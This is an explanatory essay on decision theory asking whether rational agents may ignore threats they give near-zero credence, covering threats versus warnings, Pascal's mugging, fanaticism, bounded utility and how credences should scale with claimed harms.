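# Can rational agents ignore threats they assign near-zero credence?

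## What a threat is, and three ways to ignore one

A threat is a declared intention to cause harm unless the target complies, made in order to obtain compliance. Using a threat to get something the target would not otherwise give is extortion. Game theorists and philosophers have written about the logic of threats since the 1950s, and much of that work deals with threats that the target has good reason to believe. A different problem arises when the target is almost sure that a threat is empty, but the threatened harm is enormous. The expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its tiny probability, can still exceed the loss from giving in. Whether a rational agent may ignore such a threat depends partly on what "ignoring" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

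In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, an agent's credence in a claim is its degree of confidence in that claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in heads. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an agent who values every dollar equally, a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40, or $10, so the agent should take it. Most people do not value every dollar equally (losing everything hurts more than ten times as much as losing a tenth), but the examples below use dollars to keep the arithmetic short.

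The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, but people often depart from it. Ellsberg (1961) observed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that in highly ambiguous situations, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates. A stranger's threat is usually ambiguous, so a person who gives in to one may be showing this kind of caution without ever having calculated the expected utility.

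### Warnings, promises and empty threats

The definition above leaves out someone who announces that he will kill you but demands nothing. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, counts him as a threatener too, but most writers on coercion use the word "threat" only for declarations meant to influence what someone does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

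In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) defined a threat more narrowly still, as an announcement that the speaker will do something he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, in Schelling's vocabulary, because she would have every reason to call. If she says she will shoot, she is making a threat, because she would rather not. A warning passes on true information about what would happen anyway, and the speaker need not be the source of the danger. In Anderson's example, someone learns of a plan to beat up another person if he does a certain thing, and tells the intended victim, which may be a great favour to him.

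The same words can be a threat or a warning. In *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of coercion, a speaker who means to shoot shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" The hearer has noticed a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a warning and stops. An employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union is harder to classify. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would close after such a vote anyway and speaks only to inform the workers, it is a warning. The handout marks the case as disputed if the employer really would close but speaks up to influence the vote. For workers deciding whether to ignore the announcement in that case, it seems safer to treat it as a warning, because a reputation for ignoring such announcements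 would not keep the factory open.

Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who does not act as one wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry points out that a conditional offer and a conditional threat have the same logical form, so "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a cure. Philosophers usually separate the two by a baseline, meaning how the target would have fared without the proposal, and only the robber pushes the target below it.

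Baselines are open to dispute. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating in return for some service. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect to happen, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to be treated. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The essay *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that "blackmail" may be only a label we apply when we intuitively feel we shouldn't cooperate, rather than a simple property of a decision problem. Anyone who wants to refuse all threats and still trade with people must first tell threats from offers, and the essay argues that this is most of the difficulty.

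An empty threat is one that the threatener will not carry out, because he cannot or because he would not. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, noted that threats are inherently implausible, since carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. Schelling gives the example of a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. You will keep the toast unless you know that he has arranged to have no choice. Ellsberg listed four ways for a threatener to make his threat more credible: bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational (being irrational also works). The target has to settle on a credence from the evidence alone, so a bluffer with no means of doing harm can still succeed if the target believes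 him.

### When complying is worth the price

Suppose a target must choose between complying and refusing. Complying has a cost, C. The harm has size H. It may come if the target refuses, with probability *p*(refuse), and it may come even if the target complies, with probability *p*(comply). The expected loss from refusing is *p*(refuse) × H. The expected loss from complying is C + *p*(comply) × H. Complying is better when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to:

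**Comply when [*p*(refuse) − *p*(comply)] × H > C.**

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an ordinary case. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Suppose Bob would pay with separate money that the button can't destroy, so that the harm is $10,000 whether or not he pays. If he is sure that paying would stop her, he should pay when he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press the button after a refusal. If he is unsure, the answer can change a lot.

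| Chance Alice presses if Bob refuses | Chance she presses if he pays | Expected saving from paying | Better choice at a price of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | $3,000 | Pay |
| 12% | 1% | $1,100 | Pay |
| 90% | 85% | $500 | Refuse |

Paying makes sense for Bob only in the second row, even though he has far more to fear from Alice in the last. In the last row, he may fully believe that she will carry out her threat if he refuses, but he doubts that paying would protect him.

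Several writers have made the same point without the arithmetic. Nozick counts a case as coercion only if the target acts partly "to lessen the likelihood" of the harm. For Anderson, a threat is credible only if there is some reason to expect the threatener to hold back once the target complies. Schelling used a small game to show why a threat may need to come with a promise. The target gets 5 if there is no threat, and 1 if it defies the threat and suffers for it. If it complies, it gets 4 if the threatener spares it, but 0 if the threatener then does what suits him best. Without a binding promise to spare those who comply, the target does better to defy him, and the threat fails.

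The cost C can be much larger than the sum demanded because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes, giving in may encourage other people to make threats. If Bob expects that paying Alice will bring another demand of the same size, which he will also pay, C is nearer $2,000 than $1,000, and he should refuse in the second row as well.

Suppose a stranger writes to Bob asking for $10 and saying that a catastrophe will happen if the money does not arrive. Bob judges that paying would lower the chance of the catastrophe by one in a billion. Under the rule, he should pay only if 0.000000001 × H is more than $10, so the harm must exceed $10 billion. If the harm would be $50 billion, for example, paying reduces the expected harm by $50, so he should pay. The stranger can name any figure, and unless Bob's credence falls as the figure rises, some figure will be large enough that the rule requires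 him to pay. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging.

The one in a billion is the probability of disaster if Bob refuses minus its probability if he pays. It is easy to confuse with his credence that the writer is sincere. Bob might be nearly certain that the writer sincerely but wrongly believes he can put out the sun. He might also put the chance of a more ordinary disaster at one in a million if he refuses and 999 in a billion if he pays, which is again a difference of one in a billion. The difference can be negative if paying would make the disaster more likely, for example by helping to buy explosives. So a target who reports only "near-zero credence" in a threat hasn't given enough information to apply the rule.

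### Three things people call ignoring

Three neighbours who live below a dam receive the same letter, in which the writer threatens to blow up the dam unless the recipient sends $10. All three keep their money and would say they ignored the letter.

Ana believes that engineers emptied the reservoir last month, so she gives the threatened flood a credence of exactly zero. She still considers the threat, multiplying the loss by zero and comparing the result with $10. She has no rule against paying, and last year she gave money to a man who threatened to break her windows.

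Ben's credence in the flood is small but positive, and he thinks paying would lower its probability by one in a billion. But when he decides what to do with his $10, he doesn't consider the dam, just as he doesn't consider the chance that a meteorite will hit the post office. If he came to think the flood was 10% likely, he would consider it and probably pay.

Carla thinks the writer is 40% likely to carry out the threat if she refuses, and much less likely if she pays. She has weighed the loss of her house and can see that, considering this letter alone, paying $10 would be cheap. She refuses because she refuses every such demand, whatever her credence in the threat.

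Each neighbour does only one of the three things, and each has something different to defend. Ana follows the compliance rule perfectly, so a critic has to argue that the evidence didn't entitle her to rule the flood out altogether. Ben's beliefs may be beyond reproach, but he departs from the rule only when the loss exceeds $10 billion, and he must then explain why he may disregard something he thinks possible. Carla openly breaks the rule if this letter is considered by itself. She has to justify that by something outside the letter, such as her reputation deterring people from sending others.

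### Why a threat differs from a natural hazard

An engineer tells the same neighbours that the dam has a hidden crack, and that $10 of grout would lower the chance of a $20 billion collapse by one in a billion. If they follow only the rule, they should treat the report exactly like a letter with the same numbers, because in both cases $10 buys a $20 reduction in expected losses. But the letter exists because its author expected somebody to respond, while the crack would be there even if nobody could pay for grout.

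Schelling took his illustration from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, who governs in the Duke's absence, holds a prisoner he means to execute. He could torture the man but has no reason to. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo desires her and threatens to have her brother tortured unless she sleeps with him. Torture has become useful to Angelo only because the threat might move her, so her brother would have been in no danger of it if Angelo had not known of her.

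A target's likely response can therefore change the probability of facing a threat at all. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, a threatener who foresees a refusal has little to gain by threatening. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* contrasts this with trade by saying that people want a trader to pick them but a threatener to pick someone else. A refusal policy, a standing rule like Carla's, can make threats less likely, whereas no policy about grout will make a crack less likely to form. How much such a rule achieves depends on how well threateners predict their targets.

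A target can also change the threatener's incentives. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000. If the chance that she presses after he refuses falls from 30% to 5% as a result, his expected loss from refusing drops from $3,000 to $550, which is less than the $1,000 she is asking for. This works only on a threatener who minds losing $2,500.

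The engineer reached the figure of $20 billion by surveying the valley, and would have reported a smaller one if there had been fewer houses. The letter-writer chose his figure for its effect on the neighbours. If he learns that they pay only when the threatened damage is above $10 billion, his next letter will name a figure above that. His figure is therefore much weaker evidence of what is at stake, even for a neighbour who thinks the letter and the crack are equally likely to end in a flood.

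## Pascal's mugging: when a tiny credence decides the choice

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the first published version of the problem, describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many threes in it. Writing out its digits would take far more material than the known universe contains, and the stranger's number, which has a fourth arrow, is larger still.

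Yudkowsky worried that such a number takes only a few symbols to state. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. Powers from outside the Matrix need a long description, so the stranger's story starts with a minute probability. But raising the number of victims from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 adds very little to the length. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh the stranger off, but feared that a machine built to follow the arithmetic would pay.

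*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in an alley and threatens to shoot him but has forgotten his gun, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger then promises to come back the next day with double the wallet's contents, and raises the offer to ten times the contents. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

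The mugger gets round this by claiming magical powers, which would remove any limit on what he could deliver. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise is one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

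*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, tells a version without magic. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger tells him that a secret organisation will soon release a plague that would end humanity. The brewery that makes his ale also develops vaccines, and only its vaccine could be ready in time, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant assigns the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined credence of one in a quadrillion. If humanity survives, ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but he buys the pint because that still leaves an expected gain of a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if an average life has 20,000. (The dialogue gives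 200, which seems to be a slip.)

Only Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat that he claims he can carry out. Balfour's stranger warns of a plague that isn't his doing, and Bostrom's mugger ends up making an offer. The calculations have the same form in all three cases, but the consequences of refusing differ. If Pascal turns down the offer of happy days, he is no worse off than if he had never met the mugger, but turning down the threat may bring about a disaster that nobody would otherwise have caused. An honest mugger must also keep his promise if Pascal accepts the offer, whereas he has nothing left to do if Pascal gives in to the threat.

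### The argument premise by premise

Bob, whose stranger wanted $10 to prevent a catastrophe, faces an argument with four premises:

1. Paying lowers the probability of the harm, if only by a minute amount.
2. There is no upper limit to how bad a harm can be.
3. The threatener can name larger and larger harms, and their badness grows faster than Bob's credence falls.
4. Bob chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

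It follows that, whatever price Bob is asked, some threat would make him pay it.

Suppose Bob would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of somebody's death, so he values a life at $10 million. The stranger's first letter threatens 1,000 deaths. Each time Bob refuses, the stranger writes again and multiplies the number of deaths by 1,000. Bob grows more sceptical with each letter and divides by 100 his estimate of how much paying would reduce the chance of those deaths.

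| Deaths threatened | Reduction in probability if Bob pays | What the reduction is worth to Bob | Response to a demand for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 billion | $0.50 | Refuse |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 trillion | $5 | Refuse |
| 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion | $50 | Pay |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 20 quadrillion | $500 | Pay |

By the last letter, Bob thinks the threat is a million times less likely than he did at first, yet he would pay up to $500. (A trillion is more people than have ever lived, so the stranger must be threatening people in a simulation or on other planets.) If Bob had divided his estimate by 1,000 each time, he would have paid at most 50 cents in response to any letter, and he would have kept his money. Some writers have proposed rules that lower credences in this way as claims get larger. Baumann (2009) noticed that Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to settle on a probability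 before telling him the size of the prize, so Pascal can't lower it afterwards.

Someone who wants to keep the $10 without penalising large claims has to reject another premise. Of the neighbours below the dam, Ana rejects the first because she gives the flood no credence. Ben and Carla both reject the fourth, Ben because he ignores small probabilities and Carla because she refuses every demand.

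Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post attacked the first premise. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less likely, since the two possibilities seem to cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. In Balfour's dialogue, Pascal tries a similar defence, suggesting that he treat two far-fetched dangers as equal. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he goes to the other, he helps keep it in business, and its bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. The mugger answers that two absurd stories needn't be equally absurd, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice.

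That answer seems right but incomplete. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, and Bob has no particular reason to expect it. If he refused because he decided that paying made the deaths slightly more likely, his choice would still depend on a minute difference in probability, which a second stranger with a better story could reverse. Another commenter complained that anyone could control such an agent with a few unfounded assertions that contain big enough numbers.

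### Fanaticism, and the devil's 50,000 trades

The second and fourth premises commit Bob to what philosophers call fanaticism. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, defines it as two claims. The first is that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some benefit so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. The second is that for any certain harm and any probability above zero, there is some harm so large that a risk of it at that probability is worse than the certain harm.

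*Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* compares saving one life for certain with funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating arbitrarily many happy lives. A fanatic funds the research if the number of lives is large enough.

A fanatic doesn't have to pay every mugger. In the definition, the probability is fixed before a large enough harm is chosen, but threatening a larger harm may lower the probability. Bob could be a fanatic and still keep his $10 if his credence fell fast enough as the threatened harm grew, so the argument also needs its third premise.

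Merely caring about small probabilities is not fanatical either. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them. The probabilities in the mugging are far smaller, and they matter only because the stakes are so large.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that we cannot reject fanaticism without changing anything else. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, holding a ticket that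 gave you less than one chance in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years.

You can respond to this series of trades in three ways. You can say that one of them was a mistake, because no increase in the payoff, however large, could have made up for that slight loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. You can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket may be better than the one before it even though the last is not better than the first. Or you can accept that you did well. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.

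The same choice arises for harms. Suppose you face one year of suffering for certain. Ten years with probability 0.999 would be worse, and a hundred years with probability 0.998 would be worse still. If every such step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then a chance of less than one in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years is worse than a certain year of suffering. Somebody who accepts this is negatively reckless and should endure the year to remove the chance. Somebody who is negatively timid will at some point accept vastly more suffering for a slightly lower probability of it, and Beckstead and Thomas consider this, if anything, harder to defend than ordinary timidity.

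Recklessness is also a problem because reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain. If they likewise preferred any certain finite harm to any chance of an infinite one, a threatener could say that the suffering would last forever instead of choosing a number. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options deeply unpalatable. They don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think readers could reasonably become more confident in that option because their paper raises new objections only to the other two.

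### The case for accepting fanaticism

Fanaticism might be the least bad option if every option is unpalatable. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their rankings. Their choices must depend on remote events that they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. And they will often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

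We can make the point about remote events without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. Kosonen, following Russell, gives an argument of this kind about happy lives, which can be adapted to deaths. Suppose Bob must choose between one certain death and a 10% risk of 11 deaths. An accident on a distant planet, which he can't influence, will kill between 0 and 10 people. The accident will kill nobody in exactly the circumstances in which Bob's risk would lead to the 11 deaths.

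| Chance | Deaths on the distant planet | Total deaths if Bob chooses the certain death | Total deaths if Bob takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9% each | 3 to 9 | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 9% | 10 | 11 | 10 |

In both of the last two columns, every total from 1 to 11 deaths has a chance of at least 9%. The columns differ only in the remaining 1%, which goes to a total of one death if Bob chooses the certain death and to a total of 11 if he takes the risk. Taking the risk is therefore worse overall by stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is worse if the only change is to shift some probability from better outcomes to worse ones. If deaths on a distant planet should make no difference to Bob's choice, the risk must also be worse when he considers it by itself.

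Preferring one certain death to a 10% risk of 11 deaths is not alarming. But a table with a billion more rows would show that one certain death is better than a one-in-a-billion risk of a billion and one deaths, and the same construction works for any probability above zero. To reject this conclusion, Bob has to say either that distant deaths he can't control affect what he should do, or that he may choose a gamble that is worse in the plainest sense.

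Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, was not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument or a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them lead to problems. He uses the St Petersburg game to object to the principle about distant events. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. A reduced version always gives one life fewer, so it is worse. If distant events don't matter, two full games, one here and one far away, should be better than two reduced ones.

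But suppose both full games depend on the same coin, so that together they pay double the full prize. A second coin decides which of the two cheap games pays one life and which pays double the full prize minus one life. Each cheap game still has the right odds on its own, but together they also pay exactly double the full prize. The full pair can't be both better than the cheap pair and equally good.

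Bob might answer that this contradiction requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the stranger's letter has only a few possible outcomes. He could restrict the principle about distant events to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell asks what could justify the principle for those gambles but not for others, and it is hard to think of an answer. This difficulty weakens the case for fanaticism but doesn't show that fanaticism is false.

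A fanatic can also be exploited without threats. Kosonen describes a fanatic who holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with one extra life added to every prize. Whatever prize the ticket wins will be finite, and he would trade any finite prize, plus $100, for a new ticket to the ordinary game. Foreseeing this, he pays $50 in advance to prevent anyone from offering him the trade, though he could have kept his ticket for free by refusing every offer. In Kosonen's view, the debate over fanaticism remains inconclusive.

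### Putting a cap on harm

The second premise fails if there is a limit to how much any harm can matter. An agent with such a limit has a bounded utility function and can maximise expected utility without becoming a fanatic. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utilities to be bounded.

Suppose Bob treats every loss above $5 billion as a loss of $5 billion, and thinks that paying the stranger would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. The payment is then worth at most $5 to him, so he refuses to pay $10 whether the stranger threatens a city or 3↑↑↑↑3 people. More generally, he never pays more than the cap times the reduction in probability.

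Unfortunately, the cap also applies to honest engineers. The grout for the cracked dam cost $10 and was worth $20, but with the cap it would be worth only $5 to Bob, so he wouldn't buy it.

A smoother limit avoids the sudden cut-off but not the indifference. Let the badness of *n* deaths be *n*/(*n* + 1 billion), which approaches 1 as *n* grows but never reaches it. A trillion deaths then have a badness of about 0.999, and a quadrillion about 0.999999. The difference is roughly 0.001, which is also the badness of a million deaths, so an agent with this function would regard going from a trillion deaths to a quadrillion as no worse than going from none to a million.

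Kosonen gives a case in which a limit on utility leads to a bad choice. One gamble produces many unhappy lives if a coin lands heads and gives one person a lollipop if it lands tails. A second produces far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If both numbers of unhappy lives are large enough to bring the total harm close to the limit, the extra lollipop outweighs the extra misery. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on harms even less believable than a limit on benefits, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also object that a bounded agent's choices can depend on how much good or bad has already happened in remote galaxies, since that affects how close the total is to the limit.

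A cap on utility also conflicts with the view that the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being. Kosonen shows that an agent who combines that view with bounded utilities will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people. For example, everyone in a vast population might face 50 days of pain, and the agent could instead toss a single coin that spares everyone on heads and gives everyone 102 days on tails. The coin gives each person an expected 51 days, so it is worse for all of them if they care only about their own expected days of pain. But if the population is so large that both totals lie close to the cap, the agent treats 50 days each as almost as bad as 102 days each. It therefore tosses the coin, because that gives a half chance of avoiding a harm that is otherwise certain.

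Even someone who thinks a cap is worth these drawbacks can't be sure it is correct. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent who is uncertain which theory of value is true and treats that uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. Under fairly weak assumptions, the agent's overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, however small that function's weight. Bob could therefore be 99% confident that harms have a cap and still be vulnerable to the mugging because of the remaining 1%. He can escape by acting only on the theory he finds most likely, but then he ignores the other theories even when he thinks them nearly as likely.

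Most of these drawbacks matter less if the cap is so high that real disasters never come near it. But a higher cap gives less protection, as the following figures show for three possible caps.

| Most that any harm can count for | Most Bob would pay for a one-in-a-billion reduction | Reduction in probability below which he refuses to pay $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 | 1 in 500 million |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
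| $80 quadrillion | $80 million | 1 in 8 quadrillion |

The last cap, $80 quadrillion, is about the lowest Bob could choose if he values eight billion lives at $10 million each and wants the death of everyone on Earth to count in full. The stranger would then gain nothing more by threatening trillions of simulated people. But at a credence of one in a billion, a threat to the present population would be enough to take everything Bob owns. Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal, who would still pay the mugger if his utilities had a high enough upper bound. With this cap, Bob can keep his $10 only if he thinks paying would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one in 8 quadrillion.

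## How low a credence in a threat may be

A high cap on harm protects Bob only if his credence in the stranger's threat is tiny, so it matters how low a credence can reasonably be. Ana, one of the neighbours below the dam, has a credence of zero in the flood, the lowest possible.

### Giving a threat no credence at all

Ana's credence may conflict with regularity, the principle that anything possible has a probability above zero. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek describes regularity as common sense and lists about a dozen proposals of it, but he rejects it. He points out that different senses of "possible" give different versions of the principle. If everything that involves no contradiction is possible, Ana must give the flood a credence above zero, because the engineers could have lied about emptying the reservoir. If only what fits with her knowledge is possible, she may give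 it zero credence, provided she really knows that the reservoir is empty.

The usual argument for regularity is that a credence of zero can never rise. Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a credence in the light of evidence. If T is the claim that the threat is real and E is the evidence, the rule is:

**P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) ÷ P(E)**

If Ana gives a flood zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule can't raise it. She could see water at the top of the dam, find explosives at its foot and hear the engineers confess, and her credence in the flood would still be zero. If she had also given that evidence zero probability, the rule would require dividing by zero and would give no result.

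Some possible events do seem to have a probability of zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. It could land heads every time, but the chance of *n* heads in a row is 1/2^*n*, which eventually falls below any positive number. Some philosophers answer that the chance of endless heads is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Kosonen replies that it is unclear how such a probability would affect a decision. The example doesn't help Ana much either way, because the coin's zero comes from an infinite series of tosses, while hers comes from trusting some engineers.

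Suppose a homeowner has zero credence that her house will flood, and the council offers her a free barrier that would save the house in a flood and otherwise make no difference. Expected utility theory gives her no reason to accept it, because it multiplies the value of saving the house by zero. This seems wrong, because accepting the barrier is better in one possible case and no worse in any other. Decision theorists call this relation dominance, and Hájek has suggested using it to break ties between options with equal expected utilities.

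Kosonen shows that this repair conflicts with Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. According to Continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B. Let A be the free barrier, B no barrier, and C the loss of $10. With dominance as a tie-breaker, Ana ranks them in that order. Now suppose she can have the barrier only by accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $10 instead. The barrier adds nothing to her expected utility and the risk subtracts a little, so she refuses. She would refuse however small the risk was, so she ranks no gamble between A and C above B, which violates Continuity.

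Most people in Ana's position would accept that gamble, which suggests their credence in the flood is very low but not zero. Zero credence seems safest for threats that make no sense, such as a threat to turn seven into an even number.

### How evidence raises a near-zero credence

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to odds than to probabilities. The new odds that a threat is real are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the threat is real divided by its probability if the threat is empty.

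Suppose a stranger tells Bob that he can shut down the national power grid and will do so unless Bob pays. Bob's credence in the threat is one in a trillion. The stranger then correctly predicts the exact second at which the lights will go out in Bob's street. If this is a million times more likely when the threat is real than when it is not, the odds that it is real rise to about one in a million. A second success that is equally strong evidence, this time at a power station abroad, raises the odds to about even.

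| Credence at the start | After one such success | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in a million | About 50% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 in a million | About 50% | About 99.9999% |

The successes must be independent. If one accomplice at an electricity company could have faked both, the second adds little to the first.

Evidence this strong is more common than it sounds. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky suggests tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the results. Beforehand, you would have given that exact sequence one chance in 1,048,576, but afterward you are almost sure that it happened.

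However, some credences above zero are practically as fixed as Ana's. Yudkowsky argues that no experience could be a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) times likelier if a threat were real, because the chance that your neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex. So someone who starts with a credence of one in a googolplex can never be convinced. Calling a credence "near zero" therefore doesn't specify whether evidence could change the person's mind.

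### Credences that fall as the harm grows

Bob is safe from every threat only if his credence in a threat falls as the number of victims rises. In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested why it should fall. He argued that what a random person claims to be able to do is only weakly correlated with whether huge numbers of people get hurt.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting rule a leverage penalty. If each person's fate depends on one decision by one other person, at most one person in a million can decide the fate of a million others. Yudkowsky's looser version allows ten people to share responsibility for an outcome, and ten separate decisions to settle each person's fate. At most 100 people then have a part in deciding any one person's fate, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being able to decide the fate of N people.

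More generally, suppose an agent's credence in a threat to N people is never more than k/N, where k is a constant. The expected harm can then never exceed k:

**Expected harm ≤ (k/N) × N = k**

The threatener gains nothing by raising N, but k, the ceiling on expected deaths, may still be too high. If k is 100, Bob could face an expected 100 deaths. Since he values each life at $10 million, he might pay up to $1 billion to prevent them. To be sure of refusing a demand for $10, he needs k to be below one in a million. Hanson's argument alone doesn't establish that, so he needs other grounds for doubt, such as thinking it very unlikely that anybody has such powers.

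If Bob had divided his estimate by 1,000 with each of the stranger's letters, his k would have been one in 20 million. His ceiling of 50 cents a letter follows from that value.

Baumann also thinks that credence should depend on the amount promised. He compares naming a probability before the mugger names an amount to a game in which two players each choose a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play that game if they had to go first. He also notes that Bostrom's Pascal already gives the mugger much worse odds of delivering 20,000 livres than of delivering 100, and that the mugger doesn't object.

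*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that this reasoning fails once the mugger claims to use magic. An ordinary man is less likely to have 20,000 livres than 100, but a magician could produce either sum in the same way. Pascal's credence should then depend on how likely the man is to be able to do magic, not on how much he promises. This objection doesn't affect Hanson's argument, which concerns how few people can be in Pascal's position, however easy the magic is.

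Bluffers can name a large figure as easily as a small one, which gives Bob another reason for doubt. But this lowers his credence in large threats only if bluffers name large figures more often than real threateners do, and a bluffer who understands how Bob thinks will name a modest figure.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed taking the prior (the credence held before seeing the evidence) from experience. Someone might find that the value of her actions roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. An action worth at least 1,000 units would then have a probability below 1 in 10^200,000. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the value follows the bell curve, falls more slowly but still gives a value of a billion units or more a probability of about 1 in 10^95. Under both curves, the probability of a value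 of at least N units falls much faster than 1/N as N grows.

Bob's experience of ordinary decisions, however, gives him little evidence about whether sorcerers exist. A bell curve based on that experience would also make him far too sceptical of real but rare disasters. If he has never dealt with anything worse than a burst pipe, a dam collapse might be thousands of times worse than anything he has experienced, and he would still doubt an engineer's warning long after his neighbours had evacuated.

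### How fast the credence should fall

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares three rates at which an agent's credence in a mugger's offer could fall as the prize grows. If credence falls more slowly than the prize grows, a mugger whom the agent turns down can offer more. If credence falls faster than the prize grows, the mugger can split one huge offer into a billion small ones, each credible enough for the agent to accept. Branwen therefore recommends that credence fall in exact proportion as the prize grows, and he argues that splitting the offer then makes no difference.

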